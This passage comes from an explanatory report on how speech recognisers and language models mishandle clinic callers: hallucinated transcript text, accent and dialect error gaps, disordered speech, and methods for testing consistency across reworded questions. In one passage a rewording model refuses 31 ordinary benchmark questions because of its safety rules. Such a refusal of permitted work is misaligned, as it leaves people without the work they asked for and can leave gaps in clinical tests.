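| OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe | 67.4% | 17.5% | 46.7% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Microsoft Azure | 67.2% | 22.4% | 23.4% |
| Intron Sahara V2 | 12.4% | 4.3% | 7.9% |

By comparison, Whisper large-v3 gets only about 2% of words wrong on clearly recorded audiobooks. Ashungafac and colleagues work for Intron Health, which makes Sahara and trained it on African English, so there is reason for caution about the size of Sahara's lead. But its score suggests that the names were recoverable from the audio, and that bad recordings alone did not cause the other systems' errors.

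Speech recognisers transcribe numbers more accurately than names, probably because numbers use a small set of very common words. But errors in numbers are harder to notice. "Fifteen milligrams" and "fifty milligrams" are both ordinary phrases, so the surrounding words often don't show which one the caller said. Drug names are hard to recognise because they are rare in everyday speech, and errors in them are hard to notice because the sentence may still make sense when a recogniser replaces one drug name with another.

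### Text that nobody spoke

A hallucination in a transcript is text with no basis in the audio. When a caller stops talking, the decoder should write nothing. But it still assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and if the audio contains little information, it may continue with whatever usually follows the text so far. A phrase it has already written can make a repetition more likely, and the decoder can then get stuck in a loop.

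*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) brought the problem to wide attention. In spring 2023 the researchers sent 13,140 short interview recordings to OpenAI's Whisper service. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a sentence to the transcript about softened butter in a mixing bowl. When the researchers ran the same recording again, it instead added a sentence about dipping sticks in egg wash.

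Whisper invented text for 1.4% of the recordings. About 38% of those transcripts contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up health condition or a false claim of authority. The true rate of invention was probably higher than 1.4%, because the researchers looked for passages that changed between two runs and would have missed any invented text that came out the same both times.

Hallucinations occurred in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. The recordings of people with aphasia also had more time without speech, on average 41% of the recording compared with 15%. But within each group, recordings with hallucinations had only slightly more time without speech than the rest (42.4% compared with 40.6% for people with aphasia). Pauses seem to raise the risk of hallucination, but they are a poor predictor of which recordings will contain one.

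When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 affected recordings in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still produced hallucinations. They found none when they ran the same recordings through systems from five other companies, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. The comparison was weak evidence for that, because they had selected the recordings on which Whisper failed, and the other systems may have failed on different ones.

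Later studies have found hallucinations in other companies' recognisers. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) paid people to listen to 3,611 clips from company earnings calls and mark any transcribed words that matched nothing in the sound. All seven recognisers, four based on Whisper and three from Nvidia, invented text, on 21% to 44% of the clips. A clinic should not expect rates this high, because the researchers picked clips on which the recognisers disagreed. But the clips were real speech with no added noise.

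Ten phrases accounted for 55% of a typical recogniser's inventions. The most common across all seven recognisers included "thank you", "okay", "yeah" and "yes". Most of these would be harmless in an earnings call. But a clinic's phone system might ask, "Are you still taking the warfarin?", and the caller might pause to look for the packet. If the recogniser writes "yes" during that pause, the record contains an answer the caller never gave.

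Such errors are difficult to catch automatically. The best-scoring detector that Barański and colleagues tried on Whisper large-v3 found 59% of the transcripts with invented text, and 46% of its alarms were false. A low word error rate doesn't rule out these errors either, since some appeared in transcripts that were otherwise almost perfect.

Recordings without speech give a simpler test, because any text in the transcript is invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an experiment in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, reported 86.9% for the same model. The type of sound and the length of the recording both affect the rate, which may explain some of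 the difference. Aparin and colleagues also found that activity in Whisper's encoder helps predict whether a recording will cause a hallucination, so the network holds some information about the problem before the decoder writes anything.

Newer recognisers do better, but they still often write text when nobody is speaking. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several on files of pure noise. Qwen3-ASR and ByteDance's Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the files, and Alibaba's FunASR for 29.3%. Faults can also pass from one recogniser to another. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers trained Distil-Whisper, a smaller model, on Whisper's transcripts.

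Models that take audio directly can make the same kind of error. *MECAT* (2025) tested several of these models on two clips without speech. For one clip, a small Qwen model reported a voice saying "I'm gonna be a daddy". Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported no speech in either clip. Two clips are far too few to rank the models.

Accent can also trigger hallucinations. In tests by Ginjala and colleagues, Whisper large-v3 inserted 9.6 extra words per 100 spoken by people with Indian accents, compared with about one for people with US accents. The smaller Whisper medium inserted 1.5 per 100 for Indian accents. As a result, the largest model had a higher word error rate on Indian accents (19.0%) than the smallest (17.6%), although it was better overall. Many of the extra words came from loops, so a small number of very bad transcripts may account for much of the increase. The five recognisers with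 a pretrained language model each inserted at most 3.1 extra words per 100 for the same speakers.

### Black speakers and white speakers

The best-known evidence on accent and dialect is the 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues. They took interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, matched 2,141 short extracts from each group by age, sex and length, and ran them through recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Transcripts with more than half their words wrong, which could be considered unusable, made up 23% of those for Black speakers and 1.6% of those for white speakers.

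The researchers then looked for the cause. The recognisers' word lists covered 98–99% of what both groups said, so vocabulary was not the problem. The researchers also tested three public language models as stand-ins for the ones inside the commercial systems. These models predicted some dialect grammar poorly, such as "he a pastor", but overall they predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better than the white speakers'.

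Koenecke and colleagues found 206 pairs of short phrases that a Black speaker and a white speaker had said in the same words, which left differences in pronunciation and rhythm. Microsoft's recogniser, the best of the five, had an error rate of 0.13 on the Black speakers' versions and 0.07 on the white speakers'. The other four also made more errors on the Black speakers' versions.

This is good evidence that sound mattered most in those systems. The white speakers all lived in California, though, and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so region may explain part of the gap. However, the error rate also rose with the number of dialect features in a speaker's English. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few of these features, their error rate was close to that of the white Californians.

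Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, examined which sounds go with errors. Their speakers read single words in the frame "write ___ today", which gives a recogniser almost no context. Typical errors were "cot" for "caught" and "pin" for "pen", pairs that many people pronounce alike. In a full sentence, context might well prevent these errors. For example, a recogniser should still get "ten milligrams" right even if "ten" sounds like "tin". The study had only four speakers from each ethnic group and tested the systems as they were in 2022, so it is better evidence of the kinds of error than of how often they occur.

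Recognisers have improved a great deal since 2020, but this gap remains. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine recognisers on Fair-Speech, a set of recordings in which Americans read from the same prompts. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with all nine. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, the most accurate, got 8.5% of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. The gap is about six percentage points, compared with 16 in the 2020 study, but the ratio between the two error rates has grown from just under 2 to about 3. The comparison between studies is rough because reading from a prompt is easier to transcribe than conversation. For a clinic, the absolute error rates matter more than the ratio because they determine how many callers end up with a wrong record.

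Ginjala and colleagues did not find that language models trained mostly on standard written English make recognition worse for other speakers, as one might expect. Among the reasonably accurate recognisers, the one with the smallest relative differences between ethnic groups and the one with the smallest relative differences between accents both had a pre-trained language model. They suggest that the amount of detail the encoder discards before passing the sound on matters more, but the evidence comes from only a few models, whose training data also differed.

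A speech recogniser that does well on clean recordings may do worse on noisy ones, and the effect can differ by accent. With moderate noise added, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell slightly, from 4.6% to 3.9%, for Canadian accents.

### Sixteen systems over four years

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether bigger models and more training data will gradually close these gaps, as developers often assume. The study ran 16 systems from 2021 to 2025, made by OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others, on eight datasets of accented English. For each dataset, the researchers measured the gap as the error rate for the accent with the most errors on average minus the rate for a standard accent, usually mainstream US English.

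The average gap ranged from nine percentage points, between Irish and southern British English, to 26 points, between Vietnamese-accented and mainstream US English. The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. In the one with Irish speakers, it widened again with the most recent systems, and the newest system's gap was back at the four-year average. In the other, the system that did best with Vietnamese accents still had a gap of 10 points.

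With only 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap has to be about 0.5 or stronger to count as significant, so some of the other gaps may have shrunk modestly without the test detecting it. The data do rule out steady, rapid improvement across all the gaps.

Metzger and colleagues also looked at setbacks, cases in which a newer system did worse than an older one. For each such pair they calculated

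setback = word error rate of the newer system − word error rate of the older system

and then took the average. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Recordings | Accent with most errors | Its average setback | Standard accent's average setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, scripted | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| L2-Arctic, unscripted | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
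| OpenSLR83 | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| ALLSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| ALLSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| ALLSTAR, hearing-test sentences, list 1 | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| ALLSTAR, hearing-test sentences, list 2 | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 |

The difference was statistically significant in every row except the Speech Accent Archive and OpenSLR83. The largest setback, from a version of Whisper to Meta's later MMS, was 65 percentage points for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language.

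But MMS comes from a different company than Whisper and was built mainly to cover more languages. Most of the comparisons are likewise between separate systems rather than successive versions of one, so the results do not mean that an update will make a clinic's existing product 65 points worse. They matter more to someone choosing between products who assumes that the newer one must be at least as good for every caller.

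The method probably also exaggerates the contrast somewhat. High error rates tend to vary more between systems than low ones, so larger setbacks are partly to be expected for the accent with the most errors. The researchers also chose that accent by its average error rate, so one very bad system could have affected their choice.

Their explanation for the pattern is still plausible. Developers almost always test new systems on standard accents, so they notice if performance on those accents gets worse. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports, and only 12 considered accent diversity at all. A system could become much worse for Nkore speakers without anyone at the company finding out. The newest system in the study dates from November 2025, so how the latest recognisers compare is still unknown.

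### First languages far from English

In *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) asked whether one can predict which accents speech recognisers will mishear more often. They used a 0-to-100 score for how distantly a speaker's first language is related to English, and tested two Whisper models and two Nvidia models on six datasets.

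Error rates generally rose with distance in five of the six. The strength of the link varied greatly, however. Across all the datasets and models, distance accounted for between 1% and 56% of the variation in errors, which leaves plenty of room for other influences, such as how well a person speaks English. When the researchers combined the datasets and allowed for differences between them, the link held for all four models. For the smaller Whisper model, one unit of distance went with about 52% more errors. (The unit here is apparently the whole range from the nearest language to the furthest.)

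The sixth dataset, Fair-Speech, showed the opposite pattern, with fewer errors for speakers whose first language was further from English. All of its speakers live in the United States, and many who learned English later may have picked up a largely American accent. Four listeners who tried to tell native from non-native speakers were right only 58.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ginjala and colleagues add that the native English speakers in Fair-Speech were disproportionately Black and Native American, and that recognisers made many errors with Black speakers, which also helps explain the reversal. Comparing only native and non-native speakers would miss the group with the worst results.

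Cheng and colleagues also examined how the recognisers process recordings layer by layer. If a network learned to disregard accent, recordings from different groups should become more alike in later layers, since only the words matter by the end. In most of the models, recordings from speakers with distant first languages instead stayed separate from those of native speakers, and in Whisper the separation became clearer in the deeper layers.

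The researchers take this as a sign that recognisers isolate accented speech rather than adjust for it. That may be right, but Canary, one of the Nvidia models, also kept the groups apart, and the separation was less closely related to its errors. A network can apparently retain information about accent and still write the correct words. The recordings also came from different datasets, so some of the separation may reflect differences in microphones and rooms.

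### Disordered speech

Illness can change speech more than an accent does. In dysarthria, for example, weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech slurred or slow. The disorder is common after strokes and in Parkinson's disease, so people who have it are likely to be among those who most need a clinic's phone line.

A person who knows the speaker and the subject can often follow dysarthric speech much better than a stranger. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) used 11,218 recordings to test whether models that take audio directly can use context in the same way. After being trained to use context, models correctly recognised 17% of the words they had previously got wrong because of a consonant, and 20% of those they had got wrong because of a vowel.

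With Mistral's Voxtral Small, new errors offset these gains, so the total number of errors did not measurably change. A smaller Google model, Gemma 4 E2B, made only about 10 fewer consonant errors per 1,000 words. A model can use context to judge which words are likely, but context cannot restore a consonant that the speaker was unable to pronounce. When a caller with dysarthria says "stopped", the model may still record "started", especially if most callers who mention a new tablet have just started taking it.

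## Testing whether equivalent wordings get the same answer

To find out how often a clinic's own system will make these errors, a tester can put the same question to it in several equivalent wordings and compare the answers. Knowing the causes of the errors is not enough to predict how often they will occur. If the tester types the wordings instead of speaking them, the test does not cover the speech recogniser.

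### From real questions to comparable answers

The tester starts with real questions and their correct answers. A clinic could take these from past calls, with a nurse listening to each recording and noting the facts that belong in the record. Researchers mostly use public benchmarks, which come with answers but are written in tidy, exam-like English. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) sampled questions from four benchmarks. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA test factual knowledge, and GSM8K and MATH-500 test maths.

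The next step is to write the variants, which Faghih and colleagues did with GPT-4.1-mini. Each request included either a tip about structure, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as casual or polite. It also helps to list what must not change. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines whether models would deal first with, say, a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 prompts for the study, under instructions to keep every number and physical state, keep the options in order and add no new hazards. A clinic's list would include the drug, the dose, the status, the date and every "not".

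Such instructions can also leave gaps in a test. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five rewordings of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions and told it to avoid negations. Avoiding negations probably prevented some mistakes, but patients use them, so a clinic's test has to include them. GPT-4o mini also refused to reword 31 questions, typically because of explicit language or content that triggered its safety rules. That is a tiny number, but a clinic's calls about overdoses or sexual health might trigger more refusals, and the clinic would not want its test to omit those calls.

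The tester then has to check that each variant still means the same thing, because if the meaning has changed, a different answer may be correct. Kostić and colleagues do not report having people check their reworded exam questions, and "Ladder of necessities" shows the kind of error that can go unnoticed without such a check.

Faghih and colleagues put every variant through three automatic checks. One removed near-copies by dividing the number of shared words by the length of the shorter text and rejecting any variant that scored 0.8 or higher. "I stopped taking my warfarin Tuesday" shares five of its six words with the caller's original sentence, so it would score 0.83 and be removed. "Ain't took my warfarin since Tuesday" shares two of six (0.33) and would pass.

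Another check used GPT-4.1-mini to decide, yes or no, whether the two questions had the same meaning and could replace each other. The remaining check tested for entailment in both directions. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "I stopped the warfarin" entails "I stopped a blood thinner", but not the reverse, because the caller might have stopped a different one. To pass, a pair of questions had to score at least 0.75 in both directions on a smaller model trained to recognise entailment.

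Five people then judged about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the automatic checks on 92–98% of them, depending on the benchmark. Agreement was lowest on GSM8K, so the researchers repeated that test using only the variants that GPT-5 had also accepted. They report that their conclusions held, which is clearly right for weaker models. For Llama 3 8B, the share of questions on which the model's usual result differed from its result on the original wording fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. But GPT-4.1's share fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%. Faulty variants may therefore explain a third to a half of the inconsistency first measured in these two models, so testers need to check variants more carefully when they evaluate better systems.

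Automatic checks can also reject good variants. A small entailment model may not classify "ain't took" as equivalent to "stopped taking", so a speaker of the dialect should review the rejected variants.

Testers have to keep everything except the wording the same. They can remove the randomness from a language model's choice of tokens by setting a control called the temperature to zero. The model then picks the most probable token each time, so the same input should give the same output, although outputs from commercial services may still vary a little.

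A model that gives the same output each time it sees one prompt may still give a different output when the prompt is reworded. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked out genes from experimental data. Some prompts gave highly stable lists from run to run, but two similar prompts led to different lists. Those two prompts also differed slightly in emphasis, so wording alone may not fully explain why the lists differed.

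The output format can also change a model's answers. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave models tasks with many equally good answers, such as "Pick a word." Asking for the reply in JSON, a format that other programs can read, raised the share of the most common answer to that prompt from 41% to 64%. These tasks have no single right answer, so the effect on accuracy could be quite different. Still, a clinic whose product fills in a structured record should run the test in that format, not in a chat window.

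Finally, the tester marks the answer to each wording separately and groups the results by question. For the factual questions, Faghih and colleagues used four language models as judges and accepted a mark only if at least three agreed. For the maths, a program compared the numbers and treated 0.25 and 1/4 as equal.

### Four questions, five wordings each

Suppose a tester asks a system four questions in five wordings each, with these invented results.

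| Question | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| B | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| C | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0.0 |

The system got 13 of 20 answers right, so its mean accuracy is 0.65. Its strict accuracy, the share of questions it answered correctly under every wording, is 0.50 (A and B). Its any-wording accuracy, the share it answered correctly under at least one wording, is 0.75 (A, B and C).

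Only question C has flips, where a change of wording changes whether the answer is right. Rewording the question would help some people who ask C but no one who asks D.

Each wording the tester adds can only lower strict accuracy or leave it unchanged, and has the opposite effect on any-wording accuracy. If the tester had picked two of the five wordings of question C at random, there would have been a 30% chance that both got correct answers, and C would then have looked as safe as A. Strict accuracy therefore means little without the number of wordings used, and a result from five wordings is not comparable with one from ten.

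Any-wording accuracy can also overstate what a model knows when a question has few possible answers. Faghih and colleagues treat it as a measure of what a model knows but cannot always retrieve, arguing that a model is very unlikely to guess the right answer when it could write anything. That is reasonable for a question like "Which city is the capital of France?", but many fields in a medical record have only two or three possible values. A system that tossed a coin between "stopped" and "started" would be right at least once in five tries 97% of the time.

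### Steady averages, changing answers

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Average accuracy on the reworded questions was mostly 0 to 5 percentage points lower than on the originals, never more than 7.3 points lower, and sometimes slightly higher. Wording seems to matter little if you look only at these averages.

The results for individual questions were much less stable. The researchers compared each model's result on the original wording with its most common result across the variants, and the two differed for up to 23% of questions. Up to 47% of the sets of variants produced conflicting results.

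Both maximums come from a very small model, Qwen3 0.6B, on maths. GPT-4.1, the most accurate of the 13 models on factual questions, did much better. On GSM8K, its usual result differed from the original one for 3.1% of questions, and 15% of the sets contained a conflict, but on SimpleQA the figures were 13.9% and 29.7%.

GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA differed by only 0.1 points between the original wordings and the majority result across variants, because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Of 1,040 questions, the model answered about 45 correctly in the original wording but not under the variants, and about 46 went the other way. On another 50 or so, it switched between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer. Those switches don't affect accuracy, but they would matter in a clinic, where a system that declines can ask the caller again instead of creating a false record.

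Strict accuracy shows how much of a model's score depends on the wording. These are results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

| Model | Original wording | Average over variants | Strict accuracy | Any-wording accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 40.2% | 72.2% |
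| Llama 3 8B | 28.8% | 29.6% | 13.1% | 51.0% |

GPT-4.1 answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly, but it got every wording right for fewer than three-fifths of them. The every-wording figures for maths are less trustworthy, because the paper gives two different values for the same models. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, they are 70.0% and 87.2%.

The researchers also tested the Qwen3 models with and without long written reasoning, and report that reasoning improved both accuracy and consistency on average. With reasoning, the 32B model's strict accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 44.1% to 69.8%. The share of questions on which its usual result differed from the original one fell from 6.2% to 2.1% on MATH-500 but rose from 15.0% to 20.5% on SimpleQA. The model knew only about 4% of the SimpleQA answers, so reasoning may have given it more ways to guess or decline. The comparison is rough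 because it includes only questions on which the judges agreed on a mark, and the number of these differed with and without reasoning.

The evidence from clinical questions is more reassuring. Kostić and colleagues included AMEGA, a set of 135 open questions about 20 cases written by doctors. A language model marked the answers against clinical guidelines, with up to 50 points per case. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score by an average of 1.25 points, and changing the sentence structure lowered it by 0.54. For 14 of the 23 models, the loss from synonyms was not statistically significant. These averages can still hide flips, as they did for GPT-4.1.

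### How much of the variance comes from wording

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of the questions. Each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. The variance of these marks is p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers. It is largest when half the answers are right and zero when all are right or all are wrong.

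Let pᵢ be the share of wordings under which the system answers question i correctly, and let p be the average of these shares over all questions. Then

p(1 − p) = average of (pᵢ − p)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The left side is the total variance. The average of (pᵢ − p)² measures how much the questions differ from one another, which is the part due to difficulty. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) measures how much the marks vary within a question, which is the part due to wording. The difficulty part equals the average of pᵢ² minus p², and the wording part equals p minus the average of pᵢ². Adding them cancels the average of pᵢ² and leaves p − p², which equals the total variance, p(1 − p).

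In the example with four questions, the total variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Questions A, B and D add nothing to the wording part, because their marks do not vary. Question C adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and dividing by four questions gives 0.06. The remaining 0.1675 is due to difficulty. The brittleness score is the share that comes from wording:

0.06 ÷ 0.2275 ≈ 26%

This score can rise even when a system improves. Suppose a developer gets the system to answer question D correctly under all five wordings, and nothing else changes. Mean accuracy rises to 0.90 and the total variance falls to 0.09. The part due to wording is still 0.06, so the brittleness score rises from 26% to 67%, even though the system is better for people who ask D and no worse for anyone else. Because a high score may mean only that few hard questions are left, it should always appear next to strict accuracy, which here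 rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

Romanou and colleagues found scores of around 50% for most of the models with publicly available weights, and somewhat above 25% for the commercial models. They note the same effect in benchmarks such as MMLU, where wording accounted for more than half of the variance. They attribute the MMLU result to many models having already mastered most of the content.

The scores are also upper limits, because the researchers ran each wording only once. Question C illustrates the problem. Perhaps the system always fails on two particular wordings. Or perhaps it has a 60% chance of answering correctly whatever the wording, and happened to succeed three times out of five. A single run cannot tell these apart, so it attributes all of the variation to wording. With several runs per wording, the tester can split the variance three ways:

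total variance = difficulty + wording + chance

Chance here means the average variance between repeated runs of the same wording. If two of the five wordings of question C fail in every run, the cause is the wording, but if all five fail in about 40% of runs, the cause is chance. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* guarded against confusing the two by running each reworded prompt four times. Chance variation is smaller for models that Romanou and colleagues ran at temperature zero, such as Claude Opus 4.5, but they could not measure how much remained.

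### Typos, stray characters and paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in many ways meant to leave the right answer unchanged. They sorted the changes into four groups and reported the most harmful change in each. The table gives the loss in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
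|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level noise (typos, missing small words, misplaced spaces) | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the question | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Added text (a persona, an emotional phrase, an explanation) | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Word-level noise hurt all four models most, but the test used a lot of it. By default, every word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, and few patients type that badly, even on a phone. Inserting runs of up to ten spaces at random points hurt Claude most, but hardly anyone does that by accident. Typos lowered Claude's score by 4.3 points and were the change that hurt GPT-5 most.

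Choosing the worst change in each group also makes a large result more likely for noise, because that group contained six kinds of change and the paraphrase group only three. But real messages often combine several problems, and applying two changes to the same question cut Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU by as much as 45%.

GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions altered by the noise and found only five that a reader could no longer answer reliably. The causes included splitting the phrase "greater than" and deleting "of" or "to" from a statement about quantities. The options in a multiple-choice question often make clear what a missing word was, but a phone message has fewer clues. If a patient leaves the "not" out of "I have not stopped the warfarin", no system can recover it from the sentence. The clinic should leave such changes out of the test rather than count the resulting records as wording errors.

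GPT-5's loss on paraphrases stands out, but it is not a reliable guide to the model. Repeatedly resampling the six benchmarks gave a plausible range of 0.7 to 12.4 points for that loss. GPT-5 also scored only 74.0% on the unaltered questions, below the 75.7% of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, which suggests that the minimal setting or the test's method of extracting answers held it back. Romanou and colleagues describe these results as a lower bound on its performance.

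Written reasoning only slightly reduced the effect of word-level noise on Claude Opus 4.5. Across three kinds of noise, accuracy fell by 2.8 points without written reasoning and 2.4 points with it. Noise also made the reasoning slightly worse, according to a GPT-5 judge, and better reasoning was associated with more correct answers.

Both commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may cope better. Calderon and colleagues found that rephrasing ordinary factual questions had no significant effect on leading models' overall performance. This is consistent with Claude's small loss on paraphrases.

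### When the paraphrases are too easy

Claude Opus 4.5 lost less than half a point on the paraphrased questions, which suggests that it has almost no trouble with paraphrases. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in that test, and Romanou and colleagues point out that this may have made the questions easier. A language model tends to replace unusual phrasing with standard phrasing, and other models may do better on text that a model has written. Some of their results fit this explanation, such as Llama 3.1 8B scoring 1.8 to 3.2 points higher on the paraphrases than on the original questions.

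The checks may add to the problem. If a language model has to confirm that two questions mean the same thing, the test keeps only the variants that a language model can interpret well enough to compare. The checking model may misread the same wordings as the clinic's model and exclude them from the test. Faghih and colleagues therefore describe their results as lower limits on the inconsistency that real users would see. That is probably right for variety of phrasing, but faulty variants and chance inflate the figures.

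One remedy is to use real people's words. A clinic could ask patients and staff to report the same event in their own way, or take several calls about the same kind of event and change only the names and dates. These wordings still need checking, because two people describing the same event often include different facts.

### Changes in ranking

A clinic choosing between two products may care more about which one is better than about their exact scores, but studies seem to disagree about how stable rankings are. Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models and found that scores fell significantly on reworded questions, while the ranking stayed fairly stable. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change altered the ranking of six models in 63% of cases.

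Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies counted changes. In the 63% figure, a single swap between two nearly equal models counts as a change. Kostić and colleagues used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. For synonym changes, it was 0.98 on MMLU and 0.89 on the clinical questions, where the models' scores were closer together. A large gap between two products will therefore probably remain after rewording, but a gap of a point or two may not, so the clinic should compare such products on its own wordings.

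### How much is due to the scoring

Some researchers argue that much of the measured sensitivity comes from the tests rather than the models. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) make this case most directly in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions. The versions differed, for example, in whether the answer options were labelled with letters or numbers. They then compared two ways of scoring the results.

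The conventional method for scoring multiple-choice questions calculates the probability the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable as its answer. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answers and another language model judged them, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the same four models also became more consistent across versions of the instructions, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

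Answers can also be scored well without a language model. On MATH, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the model judge's. The problem is scoring methods that miss correct answers written in an unexpected form.

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* by controlling what the models had learned. They trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, then gave each the same science questions in its own language. When scored by the probability they gave each answer option, the English model got 71.6% and the Spanish one 66.3%. The gap disappeared when the models had to write out their answers, a much harder task for such small models, with scores of 33.1% for English and 33.2% for Spanish.

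To correct the conventional method, Janeiro and colleagues had another model write up to five more versions of every option, right and wrong. Each option then counts with the most probable of its versions:

score of option i = the highest value of log P(version j of option i | question)

This reduced a gap between models with the same knowledge from more than two points to less than one. It tests whether a model knows a fact in some form but, as the researchers note, not whether the model is robust to all phrasings. A clinic that used it would be judging its system more leniently than callers can, because they need the system to understand the wording they use.

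Probabilities can also differ without the model being at fault. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that two paraphrases can carry different amounts of information, so there is no theoretical reason for a model to assign them equal probability. A clinic only needs both wordings to produce the same record.

The objection probably applies to part of *Brittlebench*. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 53.8% on the unaltered GSM8K problems, while the much smaller and older Llama 3 8B scored 77.8% on the sample Faghih and colleagues used. Such a low score is hard to explain unless the scoring missed many right answers. In the separate analysis of Claude's reasoning, Romanou and colleagues left out questions where their program could not extract an answer. Word-level noise then lowered the score by 2.8 points, compared with 4.3 to 6.5 points for the same kinds of noise in the main results. Some of that difference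 may come from how the two analyses weighted the benchmarks.

But scoring does not explain all of the changes in the results. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 300 questions under all 12 versions of the instructions. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, at least one version changed the result. Hua and colleagues read this as a sign that the instructions have minimal impact, but in a clinic it would be a serious problem. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the result changed for almost half of the questions. The experiment varied only the instructions around each question, so it is weak evidence about callers who phrase things differently.

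Faghih and colleagues also used written answers and model judges, kept the marking rules the same for every wording, and still found flips in every model with more than a handful of right answers. The evidence suggests that rigid scoring has exaggerated the swings in average accuracy, sometimes enormously, but that many of the changes on individual questions are real.

Strict scoring is also sometimes appropriate. On HumanEval, a programming test, word-level noise cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model's approach was often right, but it copied the broken words from the question into its code, writing "numbe r" for "number", and the code would not run. Similarly, if a patient types "warfrin" and the model copies that into the drug field of a clinic's record, a lenient judge would mark it as correct, but a program that checks for dangerous drug combinations might not find the drug.

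## Testing dialect and patients' own ways of describing illness

Most rewordings used to test a system turn one piece of standard English into another. They are weak evidence of how a clinic's system will handle a caller who says "ain't took", or a patient who never uses a medical term and describes an illness through the trouble it causes at work. A clinic that serves such people has to test its system on their language separately. These tests are also harder to write, because someone who doesn't speak a dialect can easily get its grammar wrong.

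### Grammar that looks like a mistake

In African American English, a stressed "been" means that something happened or began long ago. A caller who says "I BEEN stopped taking the warfarin" stopped taking it a long time ago. In a study published in 1975, the linguist John Rickford asked Black and white Americans what they understood from "She BEEN married". Nearly all the Black respondents took it to mean that she was still married, but only about a third of the white respondents did.

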